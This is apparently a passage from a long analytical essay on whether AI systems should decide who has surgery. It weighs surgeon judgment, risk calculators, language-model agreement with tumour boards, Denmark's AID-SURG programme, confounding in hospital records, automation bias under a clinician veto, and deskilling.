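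One patient had a bleeding bowel tumour, needed repeated transfusions and was in poor general condition. She fell into the highest risk group, and many of the team debated whether to operate, until a surgeon exclaimed, "But she is bleeding!" Most of them then changed their view. Her anaemia made surgery look dangerous, but the tumour was causing it, and surgery would remove the tumour.

In interviews afterwards, surgeons said they wanted to be free to disagree with the model. They feared that daily use would lead them to stop questioning it, and that high scores would deter teams from operations patients needed. One wanted to see which factors were driving a patient's score, because a surgeon can treat anaemia but not old age.

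They also wanted the tool to make treatment more consistent, since a patient's treatment could depend on who attended the conference. The teams did differ on one frail patient. One team recommended palliative care and another radiation. A third would remove part of the bowel if the patient was fit enough, and the fourth would either do that or offer palliative care. The teams had different information about the patient, so this doesn't reliably measure how much surgeons disagree. Still, leaving the decision to the surgeon may lead to quite different treatment at different hospitals.

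Bräuner and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were generally those most interested in the tool. The interviewer had also trained them to use it, which may have discouraged criticism. Several surgeons thought their own estimates were close to the model's and their colleagues' were further from it.

### Whether the surgeon has to decide

Across these studies, patients and surgeons want the surgeon to do five things. None clearly requires the surgeon to make the decision personally, but most require more than signing a form.

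| What the surgeon does | Who asks for it | Does she have to make the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the choice to the patient's values | Patients in Ben Hmido and colleagues and Gould and colleagues | Disputed |
| Notices what the data leave out | Cancer specialists in Bräuner and colleagues | No, but a clinician has to see the case first |
| Explains the decision | Patients in Ben Hmido and colleagues, a caregiver in Parsons and colleagues | No |
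| Overrides a bad decision | Patients in Ben Hmido and colleagues, cancer specialists in Bräuner and colleagues | No, but she needs the time and power to stop it |
| Answers for the result | Surgeons in Pecqueux and colleagues, who worry about liability | Not necessarily |

Explaining an operation is the easiest of the surgeon's tasks to separate from deciding whether to operate. Junior doctors already explain operations that a senior surgeon chose. But a surgeon who doesn't know why an AI selected a patient for surgery can only report the decision, so this task requires a system whose reasons she can follow.

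A surgeon can have the power to override a machine even if the machine chooses first, though surgeons with that power may not catch its errors. A surgeon can also be responsible for a decision someone else makes, as when a senior surgeon answers for a trainee. But it seems unfair to hold a surgeon responsible for a choice she had no chance to review.

The bleeding patient is the best argument for having a surgeon review every case. Her low haemoglobin was in the data, but the team also understood its cause. AID-SURG predicts the risk of dying after surgery, whereas the decision also depends on what would happen without the operation. A developer could build a system that compares the two, and it might have handled her correctly. But the next patient might have a different complication that nobody had thought to include, and a hospital can't know in advance which patients will have one. If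 a surgeon therefore has to approve every case first, the system is no longer autonomous.

### Whether a machine can weigh a patient's values

Many people who want a surgeon to decide think that a machine can calculate probabilities but cannot judge what they mean to a patient. Software might estimate a 15% chance that a woman's bowel join would leak. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how she would feel about living with a stoma, and she may only find that out by talking to someone she trusts. On this view, a good surgeon notices when she is frightened or has misunderstood, and recommends the treatment that suits her life.

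The simulated conferences support part of this argument. For one patient in the highest risk group, three of the four teams recommended a good talk about risks and wishes, followed by removal of the right side of the colon if the patient wanted surgery. Those teams had chosen the operation but left the decision about whether to have it to that conversation.

The reply is that a system can ask patients about their values and use the answers to weight the outcomes, as the treatment threshold requires. Suppose, using invented scores, that a patient rates her life at 100 with a sound join, 40 after a leak and 85 with a stoma. If the risk of a leak is 15%, the join scores 91 on average (0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 40), which is more than 85, so she should have the join. If she rated life with a stoma at 94, the stoma would be better. One of the Melbourne knee patients suggested something similar, a questionnaire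 for patients to complete before they met the surgeon.

Surgeons are also imperfect at bringing values into a decision. Hoffmann (2025) notes that about one-third of surgical patients report not sharing enough in the decision. A surgeon may also act on her own feelings rather than the patient's. In the Danish and Norwegian interviews, a specialist complained about colleagues who feel sorry for a patient with a holiday home in Provence and promise him something they may not be able to deliver. A program that asked every patient the same questions might do better than a hurried or sentimental surgeon.

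In the Vanderbilt interviews, 32% of patients wanted the robot to have a high level of control over "considering patient preferences", second only to controlling the instruments. This is surprising because the patients also said that robots lacked empathy. They may have wanted a robot to follow their wishes rather than work out what those wishes were.

The harder problem for the reply is that the weights patients give to outcomes change. In *Preferences for treatment outcomes in rectal cancer*, Miles, Steele and colleagues used a choice experiment to measure how patients and healthy volunteers valued treatment outcomes. People who had lived with a stoma, or with the bowel problems that can follow surgery, were more tolerant of them. A new patient who scores life with a stoma at 50 might score it at 80 a year after getting one. A system that uses her present score may steer her away from a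 treatment she would have come to accept, while one that uses the scores of experienced patients puts other people's values ahead of hers.

A surgeon faces the same dilemma. She can introduce the patient to someone who has a stoma, and software could show the patient such a person's account. Either could then repeat the question, but neither can calculate which of the patient's answers should count. Some patients would rather not answer at all. One man with glioblastoma said that the doctors were the experts and that he wanted to follow their direction. That gives a program no weights to use. He trusted that particular team and might not trust a program in the same way.

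The reply therefore refutes the claim that only a human can bring values into a decision, but patients still need help working out what their values are. A surgeon can give that help without making the decision. If the right choice depends on what the patient values, the patient has the best claim to make it.

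## How well algorithms judge the risks of an operation

Risk calculators have tended to predict how an operation will affect a patient more accurately than surgeons do. There is much less evidence that a program would choose the right patients for surgery, partly because hospital records don't show how patients would have fared with a treatment they didn't get.

### How often surgeons misjudge

For an audit published in 2002, Healey, Shackford and colleagues followed the inpatients of four surgical services at a university hospital and recorded complications as they arose (*Complications in surgical patients. Discussion*). The attending surgeon and others on the service then judged whether each complication was avoidable. They blamed errors in care for almost half the complications and concluded that errors had contributed to 38 of 128 deaths. *Personalized decision-making for acute cholecystitis*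 (Filiberto, Efron and colleagues, 2022) reports that errors of diagnosis and judgment were the second most common cause of preventable harm in the audit. It gives the audit's size as 4,743 patients, although the four services add up to 4,658.

The reviewers knew how each case had ended, which makes a reasonable decision look like a mistake when the patient has died. They were also judging their own service, which may have made them lenient. But the audit's findings are not unusual. HealthDay's *Adverse Events Occur in More Than One-Third of Patients Admitted for Surgery* (2024) describes a study of 1,009 surgical patients at 11 US hospitals, in which more than half of the adverse events were potentially preventable.

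Surgeons blame their own errors on lapses in judgment more often than on system problems or lack of knowledge. Shanafelt, Balch and colleagues (2009), in *Burnout and Medical Errors Among American Surgeons*, asked members of the American College of Surgeons whether they were concerned that they had made a major medical error in the past three months. Of the 7,905 who replied, 700 (8.9%) said yes. When asked for the main cause, 31.8% chose a lapse in judgment, 15.1% a system problem, such as someone misreading an order, and 4.5% a lack of knowledge.

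These figures reflect surgeons' impressions, and surgeons don't notice all their errors. An anxious surgeon may also blame herself for a complication nobody could have prevented. Only 32% of the surgeons invited took part. The answers still weaken one common argument for using machines, which is that they don't get tired. Just 6.9% of the surgeons blamed fatigue, and neither working hours nor nights on call predicted errors once the researchers allowed for burnout, depression and other factors.

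None of these studies measures how often surgeons are wrong about whether to operate. Marsh, Turrentine and colleagues (2024), in *Judgment Errors in Surgical Care*, found errors of judgment in the care of 31 of 170 surgical patients (18%) who had complications or died at one US hospital. But an error of judgment could equally be a badly chosen incision or a drug given too late. The 18% is also a share of patients who did badly, not of all decisions, and it leaves out anyone a surgeon wrongly sent home. The referral rule described earlier requires the surgeon's probability of error for a particular kind of case, which this research doesn't provide.

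### Surgeons and risk calculators

Filiberto and colleagues directly compared surgeons with a calculator. At a meeting in one teaching hospital, 50 surgeons and trainees read about a 58-year-old man with an inflamed gallbladder. In the moderate version of the case, he was otherwise stable. In the severe version, his gallbladder had perforated, he was delirious and his organs were beginning to fail. His surgeon could remove the gallbladder or drain it through the skin. The researchers also entered both versions into the most widely used American risk calculator, from the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP).

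| | Moderate case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator's risk of a serious complication after removal | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| Surgeons' most common estimate of that risk | 5–10% | Over 20% |
| Surgeons likely or very likely to recommend removal | 98% | 32% |

The surgeons roughly matched the calculator on the moderate case but were far more pessimistic about the severe one. Their recommendations were also a poor match for their own predictions. In the severe case, 62% thought the man had less than an even chance of recovering within 30 days if they drained the gallbladder, compared with 38% if they removed it. They expected similar complication rates from both, yet most didn't recommend removal. Filiberto and colleagues conclude that surgeons were putting the avoidance of surgical complications ahead of the patient's interests, perhaps because a bad complication distresses the surgeon, damages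 their reputation and can lead to a lawsuit.

That conclusion is too strong. The survey didn't ask about the risk of death, and a surgeon might reasonably accept a slower recovery in return for a better chance of survival. The gap between 9.2% and "over 20%" also doesn't show that the surgeons were wrong. The patient is hypothetical, so there is no real outcome to compare with either estimate, and a calculator that uses only a few inputs may underestimate the danger to a delirious man with a perforated gallbladder.

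In two earlier comparisons that Filiberto and colleagues cite, the calculators predicted complications better than surgeons did. One was a 2019 pilot study of MySurgeryRisk, a machine-learning program from the University of Florida. Azra Bihorac, who helped develop the program, is also an author of the gallbladder survey.

MySurgeryRisk has since grown. It was trained on the records of more than 60,000 patients and predicts nine complications, including sepsis, kidney injury and death in hospital within 30 days (Davidson, Ray and colleagues, 2025, *Human-Centered Development of an Explainable AI Framework for Real-Time Surgical Risk Surveillance*). It takes data automatically from the patient's record, a practical advantage over the NSQIP calculator, which doctors found so laborious to fill in that they used it only for patients they already considered high-risk.

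Davidson and colleagues asked 20 surgeons and anaesthesiologists how they judge whether a patient can survive an operation. Many of their answers concerned things that hospitals don't record reliably, such as frailty, recent weight loss, cognitive impairment and the ability to climb stairs, all of which strongly influenced their judgement. One anaesthesiologist said that a man who looks very sick but runs ten miles a day is quite different from one who struggles to get out of bed.

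A surgeon who meets the patient can therefore have important information that the program lacks, but she may not use it. Several of the doctors said they made an initial decision about surgery from the chart, before the patient came to the clinic.

Good results for one calculator are also weak evidence that another is accurate. *From Traditional Risk Factors to Machine Learning Models*, a review of models that predict complications of colorectal cancer surgery, rated most of the studies at high risk of bias. Many handled missing data badly, didn't check calibration or never tested the model on patients from elsewhere. One serious weakness is enough for a high-risk rating, but a hospital would still need those checks before letting a model make decisions.

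### Language models and tumour boards

Risk calculators estimate what will happen after surgery. A large language model can also recommend a treatment. Researchers usually test these recommendations by comparing them with those of a tumour board, the meeting at which specialists agree on each cancer patient's care. *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* (Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis, 2026) reviews these comparisons for bowel cancer.

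| Cases | Agreement with the board |
|---|---|
| 1,423 cases, three language models | 62.5–65.4% |
| 100 patients, before treatment | 72.5% |
| The same study, after treatment | 82.8% |
| 30 selected patients with advanced, recurrent or multiple cancers | 86.7% |
| 30 patients whose cancer had spread to the liver | 66.7% |
| The same 30, once the model knew whether surgery could remove the tumours | 93.3% |

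Most of these recommendations combine surgery with chemotherapy, radiation and monitoring, so the percentages don't isolate the decision to operate. The liver study comes closest to isolating it, and agreement there rose from 20 patients to 28 when the researchers told the model whether the tumours could be surgically removed. But that judgment is a large part of the decision to operate, and a person had already made it, so the model was good at working out what treatment followed from it.

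In the study of 1,423 cases, the models agreed with the board less often when the cancer had spread, and their answers were more likely to change between runs when information about the tumour was incomplete. The main analysis excluded those unstable cases, but an autonomous system would have to decide them or refer them to a clinician. Elsewhere, agreement was lower for older patients and those in poor general health, for whom surgery is also most dangerous. In a study of 20 cases that concerned drug treatment, ChatGPT-4 relied on weak or preclinical evidence more often than the human board did. Newer models may do better in all these respects.

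A more basic problem is that agreement with a board measures how often a program makes the same choice as the board, not how often that choice is right. A board might choose correctly between surgery and no surgery for 80 out of 100 patients, and a program might agree with it on 65. If the 35 disagreements include all 20 of the board's mistakes, the program is right for 85 patients. If the board was right in all 35, the program is right for only 45. A program with 65% agreement could therefore be better than the board or much worse. A program that agreed on all 100 patients would be right for 80, because it would repeat all the board's mistakes.

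The score also depends on which board the program is compared with. Watson for Oncology, an older system, matched the recommendations of colorectal cancer boards in 66.9% of cases in one study and 91% in another. In the simulated Danish and Norwegian conferences, four teams of specialists disagreed on what to recommend for the same frail patient, so no program could have matched all of them.

In the study of 100 patients, researchers also checked the pre-treatment disagreements between ChatGPT-4 and the board against the German national guideline. Where the two differed substantially, the board's choice followed the guideline in 94.1% of cases, which suggests that ChatGPT-4 was usually wrong. Where they differed only in part, both choices followed the guideline in 70% of cases, so many of those differences may not have been errors. Guidelines can't settle every disagreement, because they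 are ambiguous for severe gallbladder inflammation, where surgeons most need help.

Nikitaras and colleagues also describe a prospective study in which a language model was used in live tumour boards for many kinds of cancer. Its input refined 10.3% of the final recommendations and replaced 3.4%. Determining whether patients benefited would require a study of outcomes.

### The Danish programme

Few risk models have advanced far enough for anyone to measure their effect on patients. *Beyond static risk scores* cites a review in which 102 of 103 machine-learning systems for surgical care predicted a risk but recommended no action. The best-known exception is AID-SURG at Zealand University Hospital in Denmark. It uses the one-year mortality model whose risk groups specialists saw in the simulated conferences.

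The model is fairly simple. In *From Algorithm to Bedside. Solving a Critical Surgical Challenge*, Elemento describes it as a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, with 58 variables such as blood results and other illnesses. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.79 on patients whose data was not used to build it.

The researchers built the model on registry data from 18,403 patients, tested it on 806 others and then used it to plan the care of 194. The model placed each patient in one of four risk groups, and each group received a set package of care before, during and after the operation. Higher-risk patients received more care, such as physical training, better nutrition and treatment for anaemia.

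Severe complications occurred in 19.1% of these patients, compared with 28.0% of patients who had received standard care. In a group of 194, that is 37 patients instead of 54. Medical complications fell from 37.3% to 23.7%. The University of Copenhagen's *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence* reports that readmissions fell by 35% and that the programme could free up about 18,000 kroner per patient.

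It is hard to know how much of this was due to the algorithm. The researchers compared patients treated before and after the change, so any other improvement at the hospital over that time would look like an effect of the programme. After statistical adjustment, the odds of a severe complication were still 37% lower, but adjustment can't remove the effects of differences that nobody measured. The study also can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the care packages, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out. Offering the same packages to patients whom surgeons considered frail might have worked just as well.

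The packages may not account for all of the improvement either. *Beyond static risk scores* cites trials in which exercise and nutrition programmes before surgery reduced complications by 20% to 40% in high-risk patients, but *Multimodal prehabilitation in colorectal cancer surgery* describes the results for colorectal surgery as inconsistent.

A randomised trial should separate the algorithm's effect from that of the packages. *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial*, from Zealand University Hospital, describes a plan to enrol 1,200 patients at seven Danish hospitals. Surgeons assess each patient's risk unaided in one group and with the model's help in the other. Both groups have access to the same four packages, so any difference between the groups should come from how well patients are matched to packages. Tundra Space's *AI-Driven Personalized Perioperative Management in Colorectal Cancer* gives a start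 date of October 2025 and an expected completion date of February 2028.

The trial is mainly about saving money. Its designers expect that surgeons working alone place too many patients in the high-risk groups, and they chose the sample size to detect a saving of about $95 per patient. They also hope to show that patients do no worse, but 600 people in each group are probably too few to detect a small difference in deaths.

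Even a clear success in the study would not show that AI can choose patients for surgery, because every participant has already been found eligible for a curative operation and, according to the protocol, the model has no influence on that decision. A side study comes closest to testing treatment choice. About 30 doctors will recommend treatments for written cases, some of them with the AI platform, to measure whether it makes their recommendations more consistent. Greater consistency would be an improvement only if the doctors converged on the right treatment.

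### Outcomes that nobody observes

A system that decides whether a patient should have surgery needs estimates of her risk both with and without the operation. The Danish model predicts only her risk with the operation, which made it a poor guide for the patient with the bleeding tumour.

Surgeons tend to operate on patients they expect to do well, often because of something the record leaves out, such as how easily a patient walked into the clinic. This complicates the obvious remedy of training a second model on patients who didn't have surgery.

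An invented example shows what can go wrong. A hospital has treated 1,000 patients with identical records, including age, tumour and blood results. Half are robust and half are frail. The surgeons could usually tell who was frail, but nobody recorded it.

| | Robust (500 patients) | Frail (500 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dying within a year with surgery | 5% | 40% |
| Chance of dying within a year without surgery | 15% | 25% |
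| Patients the surgeons operated on | 400 | 100 |

Of the 500 patients who had surgery, 60 died (20 robust and 40 frail), which is 12%. Of the 500 who did not, 115 died (15 robust and 100 frail), which is 23%. A model trained on these records would predict a 12% risk with surgery and a 23% risk without it. Both predictions are well calibrated and would remain so for new patients as long as the same surgeons kept choosing whom to operate on.

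An autonomous system would compare 12% with 23% and operate on all 1,000 patients, of whom 225 would die (25 robust and 200 frail). The surgeons' choices led to 175 deaths, and operating on nobody would have led to 200. The 12% came from the mostly robust patients whom the surgeons had picked, so it would no longer hold once the system operated on everyone.

Collecting a million records of the same kind would only make the two misleading figures more precise. Real records contain hints of frailty, such as low blood protein, so the error would usually be smaller than in this example, but nobody can tell how much smaller from the records alone.

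A hospital would notice this mistake, because the death rate after surgery would be 22.5%, nearly double the predicted 12%. The opposite mistake, wrongly refusing surgery to a group of patients, is easier to miss, because the hospital stops learning how such patients do after surgery and their deaths may look like the expected course of the disease. ASCO AI in Oncology's *How AI Is Shaping Decision-Making in Lung Cancer Across Disciplines* (2026), a report from a lung cancer conference, states that nobody can reverse the consequences of a decision not to operate, and that regulators have yet to approve any AI tool for choosing lung cancer treatment.

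### What randomisation and causal methods would add

In a randomised trial, chance determines who has the operation, so both groups have about the same mix of robust and frail patients. If the hospital in the example randomly assigned 500 patients to surgery and 500 to no surgery, it could expect death rates of about 22.5% with surgery and 20% without. The 11-point advantage that surgery seemed to have in the records would disappear.

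A trial of this size has a margin of error of about five points, so it couldn't show whether surgery was slightly harmful or slightly beneficial on average. It would be far more useful if the researchers also recorded frailty. They would then probably see that surgery lowers the death rate from 15% to 5% among robust patients and raises it from 25% to 40% among frail patients. A system would need this information to decide which patients should have surgery.

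Mihaela Aldea, a cancer specialist quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks for this kind of evidence when AI is used to select a cancer drug. A prognostic marker shows how a patient is likely to fare, while a predictive marker shows whether a particular treatment will help the patient. She says researchers should ideally establish that a marker is predictive by running a randomised trial of at least two treatments and showing that the treatments' effects depend on the marker. The Danish model is prognostic by that standard.

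For severe gallbladder inflammation, Filiberto and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 300,000 patients in which those who had the gallbladder removed did better than those who had it drained. None of the studies in it was randomised, so the difference might have arisen because surgeons operated on healthier patients. A later randomised trial with only 142 high-risk patients also found fewer major complications after removal. This gave good grounds for believing the earlier result, which the records alone had not.

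Doctors can't ethically randomise a patient in a trial when one option is clearly worse, and many patients won't let chance decide whether they have brain surgery. In these cases researchers can try to make a fair comparison from the records. If the hospital in the example had recorded frailty, an analyst could calculate the death rates for robust and frail patients separately, average them over all 1,000 people and get 22.5% and 20% without a trial. This method corrects only for recorded differences between patients.

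Another method uses disagreement among surgeons. In an earlier survey that Filiberto and colleagues describe, more than 30% of surgeons were highly likely to recommend removing an inflamed appendix, while more than 20% were highly unlikely to. If Monday's patients happen to see a surgeon who operates readily, and similar patients on Tuesday see a cautious one, comparing their outcomes can show what the extra operations achieved. This works only if the two surgeons are equally good at everything else. It also can't measure the effect of surgery on patients on whom both surgeons would have operated, though a better decision rule would help most in the doubtful cases.

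Filiberto and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to good outcomes, could one day choose between removing and draining a gallbladder. If it learned from ordinary hospital records, it would face the same problem as the model in the example. With patients' consent, a hospital could reduce the problem by choosing the treatment at random in a small share of cases where the predicted benefit of surgery is close to zero. The hospital would then keep learning what happens to similar patients under both treatments.

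## Whether a clinician with a veto catches the machine's errors

More than half of Americans told Gallup that they would be comfortable with AI making medical decisions if a doctor could override them. But a veto doesn't reliably catch the AI's errors. In two experiments, clinicians who were shown wrong AI advice reached the right answer at most half the time. A veto can even add errors if the AI is usually right, because clinicians also overturn good decisions.

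### What the surgeon needs

Suppose an AI system puts the woman with the probable glioblastoma on the operating list, and a surgeon has to decide whether to veto the operation. If the surgeon sees only the system's tumour outline and survival estimate, she can't tell whether the outline is wrong. To check it, she needs information other than the system's output, such as the original scan or her own examination of the patient.

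Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to choose treatments for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using an AI system and the patients' records. Eleven said the next step should be a bedside check. Such checks, like raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether she would respond to more fluid, would provide information the AI did not have.

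The surgeon also needs time to review each case properly. If a review takes 20 minutes, reviewing 1,000 patients takes about 333 hours, and a hospital that bought the system to save surgeons' time will be tempted to shorten the reviews.

The clinician must also be free to disagree. If accepting a decision takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification, or if managers count rejections against her, she has a reason to agree when in doubt. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, proposes interfaces that make disagreement easy and require explicit confirmation before a recommendation enters the medical record. The proposal is sensible, but Gitau doesn't test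 it in the essay.

### When a veto adds errors

In this invented example, a machine makes 100 decisions about whether to operate, and five are wrong. A surgeon reviews all 100. She corrects 40% of the wrong decisions, which is two, and leaves three. She also overturns 5% of the 95 right ones, which adds 4.75 new errors and raises the total from 5 to 7.75.

Although this surgeon overrules wrong decisions eight times as readily as right ones, about 70% of her overrides (4.75 of 6.75) are mistakes, because right decisions are so much more common.

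Let m be the machine's error rate, k the share of its errors that the surgeon corrects, and w the share of its right decisions that she overturns.

Error rate with the veto = m × (1 − k) + (1 − m) × w

The veto reduces errors when this is less than m, which means when

k / w > (1 − m) / m

At a 5% error rate, the right-hand side is 95/5. The share of errors she catches must therefore exceed 19 times the share of right decisions she overturns. The better the machine, the harder this is:

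| Machine's error rate | k must exceed w by a factor of | Most right decisions she may overturn if she catches 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

The rule counts all mistakes equally, which understates the veto's value in surgery. Suppose all 100 decisions were decisions to operate. An unnecessary operation is permanent, while a patient whose operation the surgeon wrongly cancels may still have it later. If a wrong cancellation counts as one unit of harm and an unnecessary operation as four, the machine's five errors add up to 20 units without the veto. With the veto, the three remaining errors add up to 12 units and the wrong cancellations to 4.75, for a total of 16.75. The same surgeon's veto now reduces harm, even though it raises the number of mistakes from 5 to 7.75.

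### Clinicians who saw wrong advice

Several experiments give an idea of k. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers graded correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

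In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to choose treatments for nine written cases each, based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination, and each condition had its own treatment. The clinicians handled three cases alone, then six with help from an AI model. When the model's predictions were wrong, clinicians who saw them chose correctly 50% of the time, compared with 62% for clinicians working alone. Those who saw the wrong predictions chose more unnecessary treatments and missed more necessary ones.

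These results put k between 20% and 50%, so the invented surgeon's 40% is realistic. At a 5% machine error rate, a clinician who catches 50% of errors reduces the total number of errors only if they overturn less than 2.6% of right decisions. The experiments provide much less evidence about w, which a hospital would need to know to tell whether its veto was helping. They also used far more wrong advice than any hospital would tolerate, and clinicians who meet an error only once in 20 cases might be less alert to it.

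Training didn't remove the problem in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. About 70% did. One group saw suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious errors, while the other saw error-free suggestions. The first group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice, it doesn't show that the first group did worse than they would have done without AI.

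A colleague's wrong advice may mislead people just as easily as a machine's. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). If so, asking a second surgeon to check the first one's decision has a similar weakness, and a hospital shouldn't compare a clinician's veto over the machine with a perfect human check.

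Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgment. A surgeon could therefore record her decision before seeing the machine's. This may be especially useful in surgery because, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes, people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. A surgeon can't observe how a patient would have fared without the operation, whereas a radiologist can look at the mammogram again.

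### Doctors who adapt the advice

The intensive-care clinicians in the 2023 study did more than accept or reject the AI's recommendations. Each treated four patients, the first without AI. The researchers chose cases in which the AI's recommendation differed from what most doctors had done for similar patients.

Seven of the 24 clinicians ignored the AI throughout. Two trusted it enough to accept at least part of every recommendation, and three either accepted each recommendation in full or rejected it. The other 12 negotiated. They might give the fluids the AI recommended but not the drug to raise blood pressure, or agree to the drug but wait two hours to see whether the fluids worked. Clinicians' choices matched the AI's 42% of the time when they saw its recommendation and 33% when they didn't. Explanations made the AI seem more useful but didn't change how often clinicians agreed with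 it. The cases had no known right answer, so the study couldn't show whether negotiating improved the treatment.

Some of the same researchers addressed that gap in a larger experiment, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). A panel of five specialists first rated every treatment option for six difficult cases. Then 228 US critical care physicians chose among the 14 to 16 options for each case. The researchers counted a choice as optimal if it had the panel's top rating.

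| How the choice was made | Optimal choices |
|---|---|
| Always following the AI's single recommendation | 31.8% |
| Physicians without AI | 47.1% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's single recommendation | 56.3% |
| Physicians who saw two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| Physicians who saw options to avoid | 42.9% |

The first row shows what an autonomous system would have done. Physicians who could override it did far better. They may also have done better than physicians without AI, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. They weren't good at recognising bad advice, since they adopted the AI's exact plan about as readily when it was poor as when it was good. Many still avoided a poor decision by choosing a plan one step away from the AI's, such as the same fluids with a different approach to the blood-pressure drug. A few said they had looked at the patient again because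 the AI's recommendation differed from their own.

This is the best evidence in favour of a veto, but it comes from a machine that missed the best option in two-thirds of cases. At that error rate, k needs to be only about half of w for the veto to help. The researchers chose these cases because they were complex, but across 6,928 patients they estimated that the same AI's recommendations were better than the treatments the original doctors had chosen. A physician's judgment may therefore help most where the machine is weakest.

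The experiment also raises a doubt about LaRocco and colleagues' proposal to show the clinician the competing options in an ambiguous case. Physicians who saw several options did no better than physicians without AI, and some found the conflicting recommendations frustrating. However, the difference between physicians who saw several options and those who saw a single recommendation could be due to chance.

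In surgery, adapting a recommendation could mean postponing the operation, ordering another scan or removing less tissue. If a hospital gives its surgeon only an "accept" and a "reject" button, the surgeon cannot make any of these changes.

### Whether surgeons would give way less

A surgeon who trusts her own judgment might resist a machine's errors better than other doctors. The evidence for this is thin and comes from a study of medical overuse, or unnecessary treatment. Wang, Wei and Xue (2024), in *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, gave 120 Chinese medical students 20 questions from a licensing exam. Each question described a patient and listed five drugs, one of them correct. Students could choose one drug or two, and choosing two counted as overuse. After answering, they saw ChatGPT's choice and its reasoning and could change their answers.

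With ChatGPT's advice, overuse fell from 36.1% to 22.9% of answers, and students included the correct drug more often. But recording an answer first evidently wasn't enough to keep the students independent. In about 38% of answers, a student's first choice didn't include the drug that ChatGPT recommended, and in roughly nine out of ten of these cases, the student then switched to that drug or added it. ChatGPT had been right about 74% of the time when the researchers tested it on the question bank, so following its advice was often sensible, but probably not in nine out of ten of these cases.

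Students specialising in surgery changed their answers less than those in internal medicine. The difference was about 8 percentage points on the stricter of two measures, which counted only active changes towards the AI's advice, and 4 points on the looser one. Surgery students made up 18% of the sample, or about 22 people, and the larger difference was only marginally significant. Wang and colleagues suggest that surgery may attract people who rely on their own intuition, and they want other researchers to test the result.

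Even if practising surgeons turn out to be equally stubborn, their patients may not benefit. Someone who seldom changes her mind catches more of the machine's errors but also overturns more of its right decisions. At a 5% error rate, the machine makes 19 right decisions she could overturn for every error she could catch.

### Loss of skill

A surgeon can catch the machine's errors only while she is still good at making the decision herself. Gitau describes how pathologists who count abnormal cells in bone marrow could lose this kind of skill. They are short of time, so software takes over the routine slides. They then see fewer cells and gradually get worse at spotting the details that show when the software is wrong.

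The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI to point out growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

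Chance alone would seldom produce a fall of six percentage points in groups of this size. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so any other change at the centres could look like a loss of skill. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a short time to forget how to recognise a growth, so doctors who had got used to prompts may have kept the skill but searched less carefully without them. A missed adenoma is equally bad for the patient either way, but a hospital could correct a lapse of attention faster than it could retrain its doctors.

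Spotting a growth on a screen is also quite different from judging whether a frail patient should have surgery, and the studies discussed here contain no comparable figures for that judgment. The risk could be greater there, because surgeons would stop practising that judgment on any patient the machine handled alone. If the machine decided the 900 ordinary cases in every 1,000, trainees would learn from the 100 unusual ones and might never know what an ordinary case looks like.

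A hospital could ask surgeons to decide a random share of ordinary cases without seeing the machine's answer. This would keep them in practice and show how often they and the machine disagree. But where the machine is better, some patients would get a worse decision so that surgeons could remain able to supervise it.

### Approval, flagged cases and audit

A hospital can have a surgeon approve every case, review only the cases that the system flags as uncertain, or audit decisions after they have taken effect. The next table compares these three options for 1,000 hypothetical patients. The machine errs on 50 of them, and it flags 100 cases that include 30 of those errors. The surgeon who approves every case is the one from the earlier example, who catches 40% of errors and overturns 5% of correct decisions. The surgeon who reviews only flagged cases catches 80% of the errors among them and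 overturns 1% of the correct decisions.

| Arrangement | Cases reviewed before the decision takes effect | Wrong decisions, first surgeon | Wrong decisions, second surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every case | 1,000 | 77.5 | 19.5 |
| Review of flagged cases | 100 | 41.5 | 26.7 |
| Audit afterwards | 0 | 50 | 50 |

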